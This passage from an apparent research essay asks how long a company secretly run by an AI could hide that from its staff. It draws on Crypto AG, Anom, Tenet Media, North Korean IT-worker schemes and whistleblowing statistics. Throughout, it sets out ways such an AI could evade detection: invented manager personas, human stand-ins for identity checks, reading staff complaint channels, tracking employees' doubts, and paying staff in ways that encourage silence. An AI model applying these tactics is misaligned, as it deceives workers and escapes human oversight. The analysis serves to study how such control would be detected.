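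Asking applicants to do something on camera has helped expose disguises in some interviews. In 2025, Dawid Moczadło of the security firm Vidoc suspected that an applicant was using software to change his face, and asked him to put a hand in front of his face. The applicant refused, and Moczadło ended the call. Better software may keep the disguise intact even behind a hand, so employers have also turned to in-person checks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would hold at least one round of interviews in person, mainly because applicants were using AI to cheat.

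North Koreans now pay helpers to get them through checks that employers have started to make. According to the FBI, Americans have appeared on camera for these workers, attended interviews and meetings, verified false identities, and given urine samples and fingerprints. Stricter checks have not stopped the fraud, but they have forced the workers to involve more people, each of whom has seen part of it and could report it. An AI-controlled company would also need human stand-ins if it had to pass such checks.

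But these checks protect employers from workers, and at an AI-controlled company, the AI would run them. An applicant may have to show a passport, give fingerprints and appear on camera, while the company offers little more than a website and an email. Few applicants would risk a job offer by asking the hiring manager for a passport.

A company secretly run by an AI could also pass several of the tests that exposed the human frauds. Madbird had no office, clients or money, so anyone who looked closely would find something missing. An AI-controlled courier firm could have a depot and real customers, and could pay its workers on time. Its only secrets would be that some managers were personas and that nobody owned the company, and checking its address on a map or calling a client would not reveal either.

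There is also a selection problem, since we know only about the cases that somebody discovered. If ten sham firms started up, five collapsed within six months and nobody ever discovered the other five, anyone who studied the known cases would conclude that such firms last less than six months. The undiscovered firms could be very different, perhaps because they pay on time, hire fewer people or have better luck. Some might even stop being shams. Madbird's staff believed they were days away from signing clients, and the BBC thought it possible that Ayad had hoped the agency would become a real business. If it had found a few paying customers and rented an office, it might have emailed staff to say that its invented co-founder was retiring.

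The North Korean schemes hint at how many cases remain hidden. The prosecutions described here involve hundreds of companies, while the FBI estimates that "thousands" of North Korean IT workers have jobs at Western companies, according to the Ukrainian news report *Мінюст США* (Сизов, 2026). One worker can hold several jobs and one company can hire several workers, so we can't calculate a detection rate from these two numbers. But if the FBI is roughly right, many employers are paying somebody whose real name they don't know, and have seen no reason to check.

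## Companies whose real controller was hidden from staff

Unlike Madbird, the Swiss company Crypto AG had plenty of real customers. It sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries and made good profits for years. In 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. They used it to sell governments machines whose codes they could break. Most of the staff built and sold these machines in good faith.

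More recently, Anom and Tenet Media also did real business for a hidden controller. Anom sold encrypted phones to criminals on behalf of the FBI, and Tenet Media made political videos in Tennessee with money that US prosecutors say came from Russian state media.

### Who knew at Crypto AG

Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, whose two writers advised the journalists who exposed the secret, explains how the buyers of Crypto AG hid themselves. A Liechtenstein law firm handled the ownership papers and believed a German trust company was the owner. The trust company believed it was acting for a West German government property office. That office passed the shares to the BND, which gave half to the CIA without telling the others. If anyone still asked questions, the engineering company Siemens could pretend to be the owner, which was believable because it advised Crypto AG on its products.

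Someone who saw through the official story would therefore probably have concluded that Siemens owned the company and looked no further. Even the head of Motorola, which helped design some of the machines, thought Siemens was the owner, though he knew American intelligence was involved. Staff at an AI-controlled company might similarly conclude that a richer and more secretive human was in charge, and look no further.

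Usually only the chief executive and one or two board members of Crypto AG knew who really controlled the company, Greg Miller said in Fresh Air's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets*. Miller is the Washington Post reporter who obtained the CIA's own history of the operation. Sture Nyberg, who became chief executive in 1970, had already been running the company for about ten years and knew who was buying it. His successor, Heinz Wagner, came from Siemens and knew nothing about cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) trained him in the autumn of 1975, a few months before he took over.

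### Engineers who made the machines too secure

The staff caused trouble for the owners mainly by doing their jobs well. NSA visitors to the factory in August 1970 noticed that the engineers would improve a machine for almost any customer who asked. Any of these improvements could stop the NSA from reading a country's messages.

Mengia Caflisch, a mathematician with a background in radio astronomy, applied for a job in the late 1970s. The CIA and NSA objected that she was too clever and would work out what was going on, but Wagner hired her anyway. She took the machines apart, found flaws that nobody could explain and proposed repairs. According to Miller, the executives agreed that the repairs would probably work but didn't make them. She also designed a new machine that the NSA couldn't break. By the time the agency had developed a weaker chip for it, 50 secure machines were too far along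 the production line to stop.

Her colleague Jürg Spörndli found in 1979 that an attacker who knew just 100 characters of a message could break the company's most important range of machines. The NSA quickly supplied a new design that removed this weakness but still let the agency read the messages. By doing his job and reporting the fault, Spörndli had helped the owners repair it before more customers noticed. An employee who reports a contradiction in a persona's story to an AI-controlled company could likewise help the AI fix it before others notice.

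Spörndli correctly came to suspect that intelligence agencies were involved. Engineers at a cipher company know that spies would like to read its customers' messages, so this explanation would have occurred to them early. Even before seeing any evidence, they would have considered it much more likely than a warehouse worker would consider AI control. The engineers also had direct evidence, because they could compare their own designs with the weaker ones that management told them to use.

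It is less clear what Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, knew. In 1976 he repaired a voice encryption machine for the Syrian army, and the NSA could no longer listen in. Wagner fired him in March 1977. The CIA and NSA opposed this because a resentful former employee might talk, and the NSA tried to find him another job without his knowledge. According to the podcast Malicious Life, he worked out the secret on his own. Frutiger told a Swiss newspaper in 2020 that he had known everything, had worked with the CIA and NSA, and had left by choice because his conscience troubled him. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola support part of this, because they list him alongside NSA and CIA staff posing as consultants. If he did know, his case shows how a trusted insider can turn against the controller, but reveals little about how unwitting staff become suspicious.

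### Insiders who could calm people down

After Frutiger left, the owners wanted a research chief who knew the secret and would protect it. They chose Mickie Grützmann, a likeable and capable engineer from Siemens. He became nervous, couldn't fend off angry customers and suspicious employees, and began to drink. The company fired him after a traffic accident involving alcohol. His replacement, another Siemens man, wasn't up to the job either.

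Kjell Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, did much better. He joined around 1980 as a scientific adviser and stayed for 15 years, and the engineers respected him. When customers complained about a weak design, he agreed with them, pointed out that it predated him and promised a better one. The NSA could read messages encrypted with the new design just as easily. After the Falklands War in 1982, he flew to Buenos Aires to meet Argentine officials who had learned that the British and Americans had been reading their messages. He blamed an old voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying Crypto AG's machines.

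Widman also had to replace his colleagues' strong designs with weak ones and justify the change to them. Crypto Museum calls this the most demanding part of his job. It probably helped that he was a real mathematician whom they saw every day and could argue with. An AI might argue about the mathematics equally well, but it couldn't meet the engineers in person.

An AI-controlled company could still have humans reassure people, as long as those humans believed the official story. Crypto AG's salesmen told customers that the machines were secure because they believed it. A sincere manager doesn't have to lie and is unlikely to break down under the strain, as Grützmann did. But such a manager could not have answered Caflisch, who wanted to know why she couldn't repair a fault. The manager would have had to pass the question upwards, and might have started to wonder about the answer.

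Insiders who knew the secret were also hard to control. Nyberg and Widman both insisted on sharing secrets with Swedish intelligence, and Widman sometimes refused to weaken the machines for a particular customer. Wagner hired Caflisch and fired Frutiger, though the intelligence services wanted the opposite. An AI that told no human its secret would avoid these arguments, but it would have nobody like Widman to send when a customer or employee demanded to see someone in charge.

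The staff used the proper channels at least once. In October 1989, twenty of them sent the board what they called a "Letter to the Tsar", complaining about the management of Wagner's successor, Michael Grupe, who was stiff and got on badly with people. The complaint was not about spying. One or two of the board members answered to the owners. Grupe stayed until 1997.

### A salesman's arrest

Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen, flew to Tehran in March 1992 on what he thought was an ordinary trip. The Iranians arrested him, held him for about nine months and asked him what was wrong with the machines, but he didn't know. The charges included spying and bribery but nothing about the machines, and the CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted to exchange him for an Iranian held in Switzerland.

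Iran set Bühler's bail at $1 million. Crypto AG couldn't raise that much, so the BND secretly paid it. The payment brought him home in January 1993, but it also hinted that the company had hidden backing, because it was struggling yet appeared to have found a million dollars.

Bühler came home badly shaken. Months of interrogation had made him suspect that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did, an extreme case of a third party triggering suspicion. He felt that the company had done too little to free him, and he talked to the press. Crypto AG fired him in March 1993, again against the owners' wishes. He then contacted almost everyone at the firm, and some of them began looking for other jobs. He also contacted Frutiger, who had secretly complained to the authorities about rigged machines.

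In March 1994, Bühler said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND, not Siemens, was behind the company. Siemens was the cover story, and the BND was one of the real owners. The affair frightened the Germans, who were already worried about costs and their relations with European partners. They sold their half to the CIA that year, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

### Why the secret lasted until 2020

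The allegations about Crypto AG were public for about 26 years before anyone proved them. Swiss federal police questioned the board and examined the machines after Bühler's accusations, but found no evidence. Crypto AG settled with him for 250,000 Swiss francs, and a restraining order stopped him from talking. When the *Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 that an NSA mathematician had visited the company, Grupe blamed "disgruntled employees". A later chief executive, Armin Huber, argued that the Liechtenstein ownership structure, which was designed to hide outside involvement, made such involvement impossible.

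The Local (2020) reports that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, and had benefited from the information. An employee who suspected a foreign plot might have gone to this service, which already knew and had a reason to keep quiet. The Swiss government learned of the foreign role only in late 2019. According to the Swiss Parliament (2020), the intelligence service had reviewed the matter that summer, before it learned of the journalists' research, but played down its importance.

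An AI-controlled company would probably lack this protection. The CIA had allies who shared its interests, but few governments would want to shield an AI that answered to nobody. Officials might still ignore a complaint because it sounded absurd, but they would have less reason to suppress it.

Proof that the CIA and BND had secretly owned Crypto AG came in February 2020, when journalists published a story based on the agencies' internal histories. By then a new company had bought much of Crypto AG's business. This company had no part in the spying, but the Swiss government suspended its export licence, and in July 2020 it planned to lay off 83 of its 85 staff. Exposing a secret controller can badly hurt innocent employees, and people who suspect there is one may realise this.

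Crypto AG provides another rough check on the illustrative rate at which unwitting staff expose their employer. If the company always had 180 staff, the number its new building housed in 1966, they would have worked about 4,300 years in total between the sale in June 1970 and Bühler's television appearance in March 1994. One public exposure in that time is a rate of 0.023% per employee per year, compared with the illustrative 1.5% and nearly 5% at Madbird. Crypto AG's rate is close to the 0.025% that Grimes calculated for people at the FBI who knew the whole secret.

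Crypto AG is an extreme case, famous partly because its secret lasted so long, and two intelligence services worked to protect it. Many years before Bühler went public, several engineers noticed something wrong and some guessed roughly why, but they had no documents to prove it. If each of 180 employees had a 1.5% chance of exposing the company each year, there would have been a 93% chance of exposure in the first year. This calculation probably overestimates how likely employees who suspected the truth were to report the company.

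### Anom and a secret within a secret

The journalist Joseph Cox reports in *Inside a Kidnapping Planned on the FBI's Secret Chat App* that the FBI ran the chat company Anom for nearly its entire existence. The targets were Anom's customers, who included drug traffickers, and the FBI and the Australian Federal Police intercepted every message they sent on the app. Anom began to gain popularity among criminals in 2018, and the operation ended in 2021, so the secret lasted about three years.

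*Inside the FBI's Secret Encrypted Phone Company 'Anom'* (2024), a talk by Cox, draws on conversations with people who coded the app, people who sold it and the FBI agents who secretly managed it. The coders had access to better evidence than the sellers. Cox found that a section of the app's code called "bot" copied the messages. Anyone who read that section closely could have seen that the app wasn't private, but this didn't prove police control, since a company might also copy messages to keep backups or to spy on its own customers. The code also showed signs of being written in a hurry and reused free tools from the internet, like that of many young technology companies.

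Anom's staff could attribute a lot of odd behaviour to its criminal market. A person who sells phones to drug traffickers expects false names, cash and managers who avoid meetings. Such a seller may feel trusted with the company's real secret and have no reason to look for another. Similarly, if an AI-controlled company did something mildly illegal, such as evading taxes, its staff might think they understood why head office was so secretive.

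### Tenet Media's invented investor

In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over a Tennessee company that CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* identifies as Tenet Media. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) alleges that RT put nearly $10 million into the company through foreign shell companies, and that the two employees worked there under the guise of an outside editing firm.

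The indictment alleges that Tenet's two founders knew their investors were Russian. They had worked for RT, and in private messages they called the investors "the Russians". But they told two well-known commentators that the money came from Eduard Grigoriann, a private investor with a career in European banking. Grigoriann didn't exist, and the indictment alleges that one person played both him and three representatives who wrote on his behalf.

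Both commentators asked sensible questions. The first wanted to read something about the investor, Grigoriann, before signing. One of the founders searched for the name on Google twice, then asked Grigoriann's supposed representatives for material. They sent a one-page profile. According to the founder, the commentator objected to its mention of "social justice", which sounded too left-wing for a conservative network. He apparently did not question whether Grigoriann existed. He signed and made about 130 videos.

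The second commentator wanted Grigoriann to call his mobile phone. A representative asked to use WhatsApp or Zoom instead, which made it easier to hide where the caller was. After the call, the commentator was happy with the deal but still wanted to know more about the company. The founder promised that everyone would have time to get to know each other.

There were plenty of other warning signs. One representative misspelled his boss's surname in at least four emails, and another signed an email as Grigoriann by mistake. Grigoriann, who supposedly lived in Paris, once announced that he had arrived for a 5pm meeting when it was 3:58pm in Paris and 4:58pm in Moscow. He then looked up the time in Paris and blamed his calendar. People misspell names and get time zones wrong, so each mistake had a plausible excuse. Most of these mistakes reached only the founders, who allegedly didn't need persuading.

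The pay was another sign. The first commentator got $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus, and the second got $100,000 per video. A founder had warned that it would be hard to cover such fees with advertising and sponsorship. The money came in about 30 transfers from companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. A note on one transfer of $318,800 described it as a payment for iPhones. Only the founders could sign for the bank account, so the commentators probably never saw these notes. They could see that somebody was willing to lose millions on their videos, but rich people sometimes fund political media at a loss.

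A producer came closer to objecting. In February 2024, one of the RT employees, using the name Helena Shudra, asked the company to post a video of a famous American commentator visiting a Russian grocery shop. The producer told a founder privately that it "feels like overt shilling". The founder replied that the other founder wanted it published, and the producer agreed to post it the next day. This producer had worked with the founders when they made videos for RT, and so had more reason than most to suspect a Russian connection. The indictment doesn't state whether the producer did. By June, the founders had allowed "Helena's team" to post videos without going through the producers.

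Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024) describes the influencers as unwitting, and prosecutors treated the two commentators as people the founders had deceived. The indictment charged neither founder. Both RT employees were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*. Investigators ended the story of Grigoriann about 19 months after the founders first approached the commentators.

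### Doubts and answers

The table compares people who had some reason to doubt what they heard.

| Person | What raised the doubt | Answer they got | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caflisch, Crypto AG engineer | Unexplained flaws | The machines would stay as they were | Left, partly because of her doubts |
| Spörndli, Crypto AG engineer | Weak designs replacing strong ones | Management preferred the outside design | Spoke to the press years later |
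| Bühler, Crypto AG salesman | Iranian interrogators' questions | Denials, then dismissal | Went on television |
| First commentator, Tenet Media | Nothing to read about the investor | A one-page profile | Signed the contract |
| Producer, Tenet Media | A video that looked like propaganda | A founder wanted it published | Posted it |

These people seldom needed a good answer to keep working. The commentator accepted a single page, and the producer accepted that the boss had decided. Bühler reacted much more strongly, but he had spent months in an Iranian prison. Most employees of an AI-controlled company would have far less reason to investigate than he did.

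An AI would avoid some of the mistakes that human controllers made. Grigoriann's slips are typical of a person managing several email accounts from the wrong time zone. An AI could keep track of every persona's name, time zone and excuses. It could also answer an engineer in Zug and a salesman in Tehran at once, and record what each had asked. If their doubts were related, it might notice before they did. At Crypto AG, by contrast, the CIA wasn't sure what Bühler knew when the Iranians arrested him.

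But a record of every employee's doubts would help anyone trying to expose the company. The CIA and BND histories proved who owned Crypto AG, and saved chat messages and login records make up much of the Tenet indictment. An investigator who seized an AI's server might find a list of the employees who had become suspicious and what each had noticed.

Faster answers also wouldn't have satisfied Caflisch, because the flaws were still in the machines after each explanation. An AI-controlled company whose products weren't rigged would have fewer such flaws to explain, and its staff would be more likely to ask who owned it or why they had never met the boss. Crypto AG had a boss who could appear in person. When the Argentine navy discovered a weakness in the company's machines in 1979, it summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires, where he offered a repair that the NSA had already designed. An AI could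 also have designed the repair, but it would have had to send a human to deliver it, and the Argentines could have questioned that person at length.

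## Records of who notices wrongdoing at work and who reports it

Crypto AG, Madbird and the other companies described so far were too unusual to show how often ordinary staff notice something wrong and tell somebody. The best evidence on whistleblowing, which means reporting an organisation's wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, comes from larger samples of fraud and other misconduct at work. However, the wrongdoers in these samples were human, and staff mostly knew whom they worked for.

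### Where tips come from

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects details of cases its members worked on. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits did. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all frauds. Customers and suppliers gave about a third of the tips.

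The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners or executives 23 months. The figure for owners and executives is probably the most relevant to an AI-controlled company, where the deception also comes from the top. Executives can override the checks that would catch an ordinary employee, and staff who suspect them have fewer people to tell.

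ACFE's figures are only a loose guide, though, because they cover people who enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources. An AI that spends its company's profits on computing power isn't obviously stealing from anyone if the company has no human owner. The figures also leave out companies like FIN7's Combi Security, whose victims were outsiders.

Many whistleblowers told someone at work instead of using a formal channel, and ACFE found that they most often went first to their direct supervisor (32%). At an AI-controlled company, that supervisor might be an AI persona, or an honest human who passes the complaint up to one. Formal channels might not be much safer, because whistleblowers who used them mostly chose web forms (46%) or email (34%), and an AI that ran the company's computers could read both.

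Organisations with a formal reporting channel detected fraud sooner, after a median of 11 months compared with 17 at those without one. This is a correlation, and companies with a hotline probably have better auditors too. An AI running a company could also choose not to set one up, and few new employees would ask about it.

A refusal to take holidays is one of the warning signs that ACFE associates with large losses. A fraudster who goes away may have to let a colleague see the accounts. An AI regional manager never needs a holiday, and staff might eventually notice that nobody has ever covered for it, though they would probably attribute this to overwork.

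### Who exposed the biggest frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases date from 1996 to 2004, and almost all were settled, so courts rarely established whether anyone had meant to deceive. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first revealed the alleged fraud.

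In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the wrongdoing. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, exposed 7%.

These figures depend on who gets the credit for exposing wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, because its reporting started the scandal, though many people credit Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive. They accept that this method may undercount employees, since a journalist's secret source could have worked at the company.

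Employees rank high partly because they come across evidence in their normal work. A bookkeeper may handle a false invoice, while a short seller has to search public accounts for signs of fraud. In a statistical comparison, groups with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, although this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to the largest cases. But few employees handle documents that show who controls the company.

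### The frauds that nobody found

Each of these samples contains only frauds that somebody discovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many were missing. They started from a basic rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught, given fraud)

The top of the fraction, the share of companies caught committing fraud, is observable, but the bottom, the share of frauds that get caught, normally isn't. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in the Enron scandal made it possible to estimate the bottom. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. These companies now had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched their accounts for similar fraud.

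The researchers compared former Andersen clients with other companies, counting only frauds that had begun before the scandal, because the extra scrutiny came too late to deter them. Suppose such frauds came to light at 3% of former Andersen clients and 1% of other companies. If the two groups were equally likely to commit fraud, normal scrutiny would catch at most a third of the frauds that intense scrutiny would reveal.

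The real data led to a similar answer. Dyck and colleagues estimated that 33% of frauds get caught, with a likely range of 24% to 45%, and that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

This is closer to causal evidence than the other results here, because Andersen's clients did not choose the extra scrutiny. The estimate assumes that they had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier accounting research mostly supports. If they had been more dishonest, normal scrutiny would catch more than a third of frauds. But even intense scrutiny must miss some frauds, so the true share could also be lower.

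The two studies together give a rough idea of how often staff expose a large fraud. Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 known cases, or 12%. If only a third of frauds become known, employees expose about 4% of the total. If a company has 5,000 staff and the fraud lasts two years (ACFE's median for false financial statements), the rate is about 0.0004% per employee per year, the same as the lower of the two leak rates Grimes calculated for conspiracies.

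Most of those 5,000 people never see the accounts. If only 50 of them could have noticed the fraud, the rate for those 50 is about 0.04% a year, still far below the illustrative 1.5% for an unwitting employee. This makes Madbird look more like an exception, although the rate leaves out staff who told the board and let it make the announcement.

### How many people speak up

The illustrative 1.5% was calculated by assuming that half of the employees who worked out the truth would report it to someone who could act. Surveys support one half, but only for reporting to anyone at all. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies, found that half of the employees who witness misconduct don't report it. Ethisphere assesses corporate ethics programmes, so the companies it surveys probably care more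 about ethics than most.

People are also less likely to report misconduct than they expect. According to EY's *Integrity-first culture*, Ethisphere found in 2024 that 93% of employees said they would be willing to report misconduct, but only 50% of those who had seen some had reported it. An employee who feels sure they would call the police on an AI boss may hesitate if they need their salary to pay the mortgage.

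Other surveys have found higher rates of reporting, but also frequent retaliation. The *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US non-profit, found that 69% of American employees who saw misconduct reported it. Of those who reported, 44% said they had suffered retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. In ECI's 2023 survey, 46% of those who reported misconduct across many countries said the same, according to a summary by Jaclyn Jaeger. These figures are based on employees' own accounts, and an employer might describe some of the same events as ordinary discipline.

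Senior people may be even less likely to report concerns. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 43% of board members said they had chosen not to report a concern in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Four in ten board members had faced or witnessed retaliation, compared with 16% of employees. Part of the difference may be that directors see more to worry about. But the human manager who signs for an AI-controlled company would also see the most of the company and have a lot to lose.

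The surveys count privately telling a supervisor as a report. At an AI-controlled company, a report would usually have to reach somebody outside to do any good. If only one in ten of the employees who worked out the truth told somebody outside, instead of one in two, the illustrative rate would fall from 1.5% to 0.3% a year. The chance that at least one of 50 employees, acting independently, would expose the company within a year would fall from 53% to 14%. For 200 employees, it would fall from 95% to 45%. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, used here to show how much the chance of exposure depends on whom employees tell.

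### Rewards for speaking and for staying quiet

In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82% of the employees who blew the whistle and gave their names said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many said they wouldn't do it again. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee stayed anonymous.

Money seems to make some people more willing to risk reporting wrongdoing. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% in other industries. Those who won a reward received an average of $46.7 million.

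The gap remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between industries, so it is fairly good evidence that rewards matter. It is still a correlation, because nobody assigned the rewards at random. Hospital staff might, for example, recognise a false bill more easily than an engineer recognises a false revenue forecast. In a 2007 draft of the study, Dyck and colleagues also reported that the rewards had not led to more frivolous lawsuits, a common concern about them.

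Legal protection had no such visible effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, gave whistleblowers at listed companies some protection against retaliation. The researchers compared cases from before and after the scandals and found no sign that employees had become more active, though a few years of data may be too little to detect a modest change.

Companies can also pay staff in ways that make silence more attractive. A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a price set now, so it gains value if the share price rises. False accounts usually push the price up, and exposure brings it down. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies gave ordinary employees more options while misreporting their finances, and that the companies that gave more were more likely to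 avoid whistleblowing allegations.

Posner (2016), a legal blog post about the study, reports that the sample contained 784 cases at 663 companies. It also reports that, during the misreporting, companies with no whistleblower granted ordinary employees stock options on an average of 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at companies where an employee blew the whistle.

Call and colleagues described their own evidence as "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why anyone stayed silent. A published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and found the results "puzzling in several respects". A fast-growing company might grant many options and also have cheerful staff who don't look for problems, in which case the options wouldn't be the cause of the silence. Some people expect share ownership to encourage reporting because, as *How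 Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains, shareholders benefit in the long run if somebody stops a fraud early.

Profit-sharing at an AI-controlled company could create similar incentives, even if it wasn't meant to keep employees quiet. An employee who is due a bonus has a reason to put off awkward questions until it is paid.

### What a worker has to know to be guilty

Dyck and colleagues concluded that for many employee whistleblowers, the more important benefit of speaking up was avoiding legal liability for a fraud they had been involved in. How much an employee risks by staying therefore depends on how the law treats what the employee knew.

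According to Krook, a person who helps with a crime is guilty as an accessory in English law only if they know "the essential matters" that make it a crime. A worker who rents a storage space for a terrorist plot without knowing about the plot is therefore an innocent agent. An honest mistake, such as believing the activity is lawful, can also protect people.

A worker who deliberately avoids asking takes a greater risk. Krook writes that such wilful ignorance, which lawyers often call wilful blindness, "might" count as the guilty mind that a conviction requires.

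An employee can have doubts about the boss without doubting the work. A packer who finds it odd that the manager never appears has no particular reason to suspect a crime, and commits none by packing lawful goods. A bookkeeper who sees a payment for iPhones at a company that makes political videos, and decides not to ask about it, is in a weaker legal position. Fedir Hladyr did not know at first what Combi Security did, but that was no defence for the years he stayed after he realised.

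Krook thinks the present rules leave too many crimes with nobody to blame. In one of Krook's scenarios, the police can't identify the person who set up the agent, so the hired worker may be the only human they can find. Krook warns that they might then have a strong incentive to hold that worker responsible. Staff at an AI-controlled company would face the same risk. If the company broke the law, prosecutors who couldn't charge the AI would probably start with whoever had signed the contracts.

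To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for people who use AI agents and for the workers those agents hire, where the risks are common knowledge. Under strict liability, a person can be guilty without proof of intent or carelessness. Krook also expects courts might come to require workers to take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents. For example, if an agent asked a worker to accept a huge transfer of money, the worker would have to make some checks first.

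A duty to be careful when dealing with an AI agent could work reasonably well on a site like RentAHuman, where workers expect AI employers. It is harder to apply to unwitting staff, who don't know that they are dealing with an agent and so don't know that the duty applies to them. A court could excuse them, but then the duty would do little about secretly AI-controlled companies. If the court punished them, it would be expecting a warehouse worker to recognize an AI, which participants in a Turing test often failed to do.

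Strict liability could also discourage the reports that would expose such a company. An employee who learns after a year that the business is a fraud can currently go to the police and truthfully say "I didn't know", but under strict liability that statement might amount to a confession. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting people who report promptly once they find out.

### When the company has done nothing wrong

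Most of the evidence above concerns acts that staff can recognise as wrong, such as stealing stock or falsifying accounts. Couriers at an honest AI-controlled firm could find out that no human runs it and still be unable to identify anyone it had harmed. The government would have no stolen money to recover, so the couriers could expect no reward for reporting it.

Employees who report that an AI secretly runs their company might also lack legal protection. Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report certain types of misconduct, but according to JD Supra, they must sincerely and reasonably believe it happened. In the case JD Supra describes, a US appeals court considered an employee's accounting experience when judging whether his suspicion was reasonable. Someone reporting an AI boss would first have to explain which of those types of misconduct this was. The law also mainly covers listed companies,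 and an AI could hide its control more easily in a private one.

An AI's secret control of a company may still involve illegal paperwork. Giving the bank the name of an invented owner, for example, could be an offence even if the company otherwise operated normally. But the manager who filled in the form might be reluctant to report it because they had signed it.

Staff might instead expose the controller by complaining about unpaid wages, unsafe vans or unfair dismissals, which people report without any theory about who owns the company. An inspector who came about an unlawful rota, like the one Luna might have agreed to for May, would probably ask to speak to the owner.

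## Experiments on pay, loyalty and wilful ignorance

It is hard to tell from a fraud case why the staff kept quiet. A bookkeeper who said nothing might have needed the salary, liked the boss or never looked at the accounts. Experiments can separate these reasons because researchers can change one and hold the rest constant. However, the sums are small, and nobody in these experiments risked their usual job.

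### The price of work that seems wrong

Swiss industries that people consider immoral tend to pay better. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) compared people's ratings of industries such as tobacco, weapons and lending with tens of thousands of Swiss wage records. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more, depending on which industries the researchers included and whom they asked. They controlled for age, experience, managerial duties and other differences, but weapons factories might still pay more for reasons unrelated to morality.

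The researchers therefore also created small labour markets in a laboratory. They divided 240 people into groups of six, who bid for work over 15 rounds by naming the wage they wanted. In some groups the job was to give a client honest advice, and in the others it was to recommend the one option that would earn the client nothing and cost a charity enough money to treat a child for malaria. Both jobs took the same effort. Wages for the honest job settled near 2.90 Swiss francs a round, while the dishonest job paid roughly 1.5 to 3 francs more.

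Before the bidding, participants had played a dice game in which they could earn more by lying about their rolls. Those who lied for profit later offered to do the dishonest job in 91% of rounds, compared with 62% for everyone else. About one in six participants never offered to do it, although they could have asked for as much as 50 francs a round. At an AI-controlled company with a harmful purpose, a generous salary might similarly keep most of the staff who learned the truth, but not all of them.

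Schneider and colleagues explain the higher wages with a simple model. A worker accepts a job if

w − c − θ × I ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of the effort, I is how immoral the job seems, θ is how much the worker minds that, and u is the value of turning the job down. To an unwitting courier, delivering parcels for an AI looks the same as delivering them for anyone else, so I is close to zero and the courier has no reason to ask for extra pay.

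For an employee who suspects something, a natural extension is to multiply I by the probability that the suspicion is right. Suppose a bookkeeper would want an extra $2,000 a month to work for a company that was certainly committing fraud. If they thought there was only a 10% chance of fraud, an extra $200 a month would be enough. Real people don't calculate this precisely, but an ordinary pay rise could well be enough for someone with a vague suspicion and far too little for someone with proof.

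Secrecy also changes who takes the job. People who disapprove of tobacco don't usually apply to tobacco companies, so those companies end up with staff who mind less. A company secretly run by an AI would hire people with the usual range of scruples, including some who would be horrified to learn the truth. If those people found out and left quietly, the company would keep the staff least likely to object.

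In a second experiment by Schneider and colleagues, with 354 people, some participants turned down work even though a computer would do any job they refused. The job was to spread a false statement about gun deaths and move donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun regulations. Workers could give up a little pay to move less money, so anyone who cared only about the outcome should have taken the job and given up the pay. But the people who had been honest in the dice game offered to do the job less often than the others (79% of rounds against 97%). One person left the experiment, knowing that this would not change the donations.

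These people apparently wanted no part in the harm, even if they couldn't prevent it. Someone with the same motive who found proof that an AI controlled their company might resign and tell nobody, as Brett and Stuart considered doing at Madbird. The participants who took the harmful job also cared about the harm. They gave up pay to reduce it in about 34% of cases, while people with the opposite job, which helped the gun-safety group, gave up pay to do extra good in only 17%. The harmful job paid better, which may explain part of the difference.

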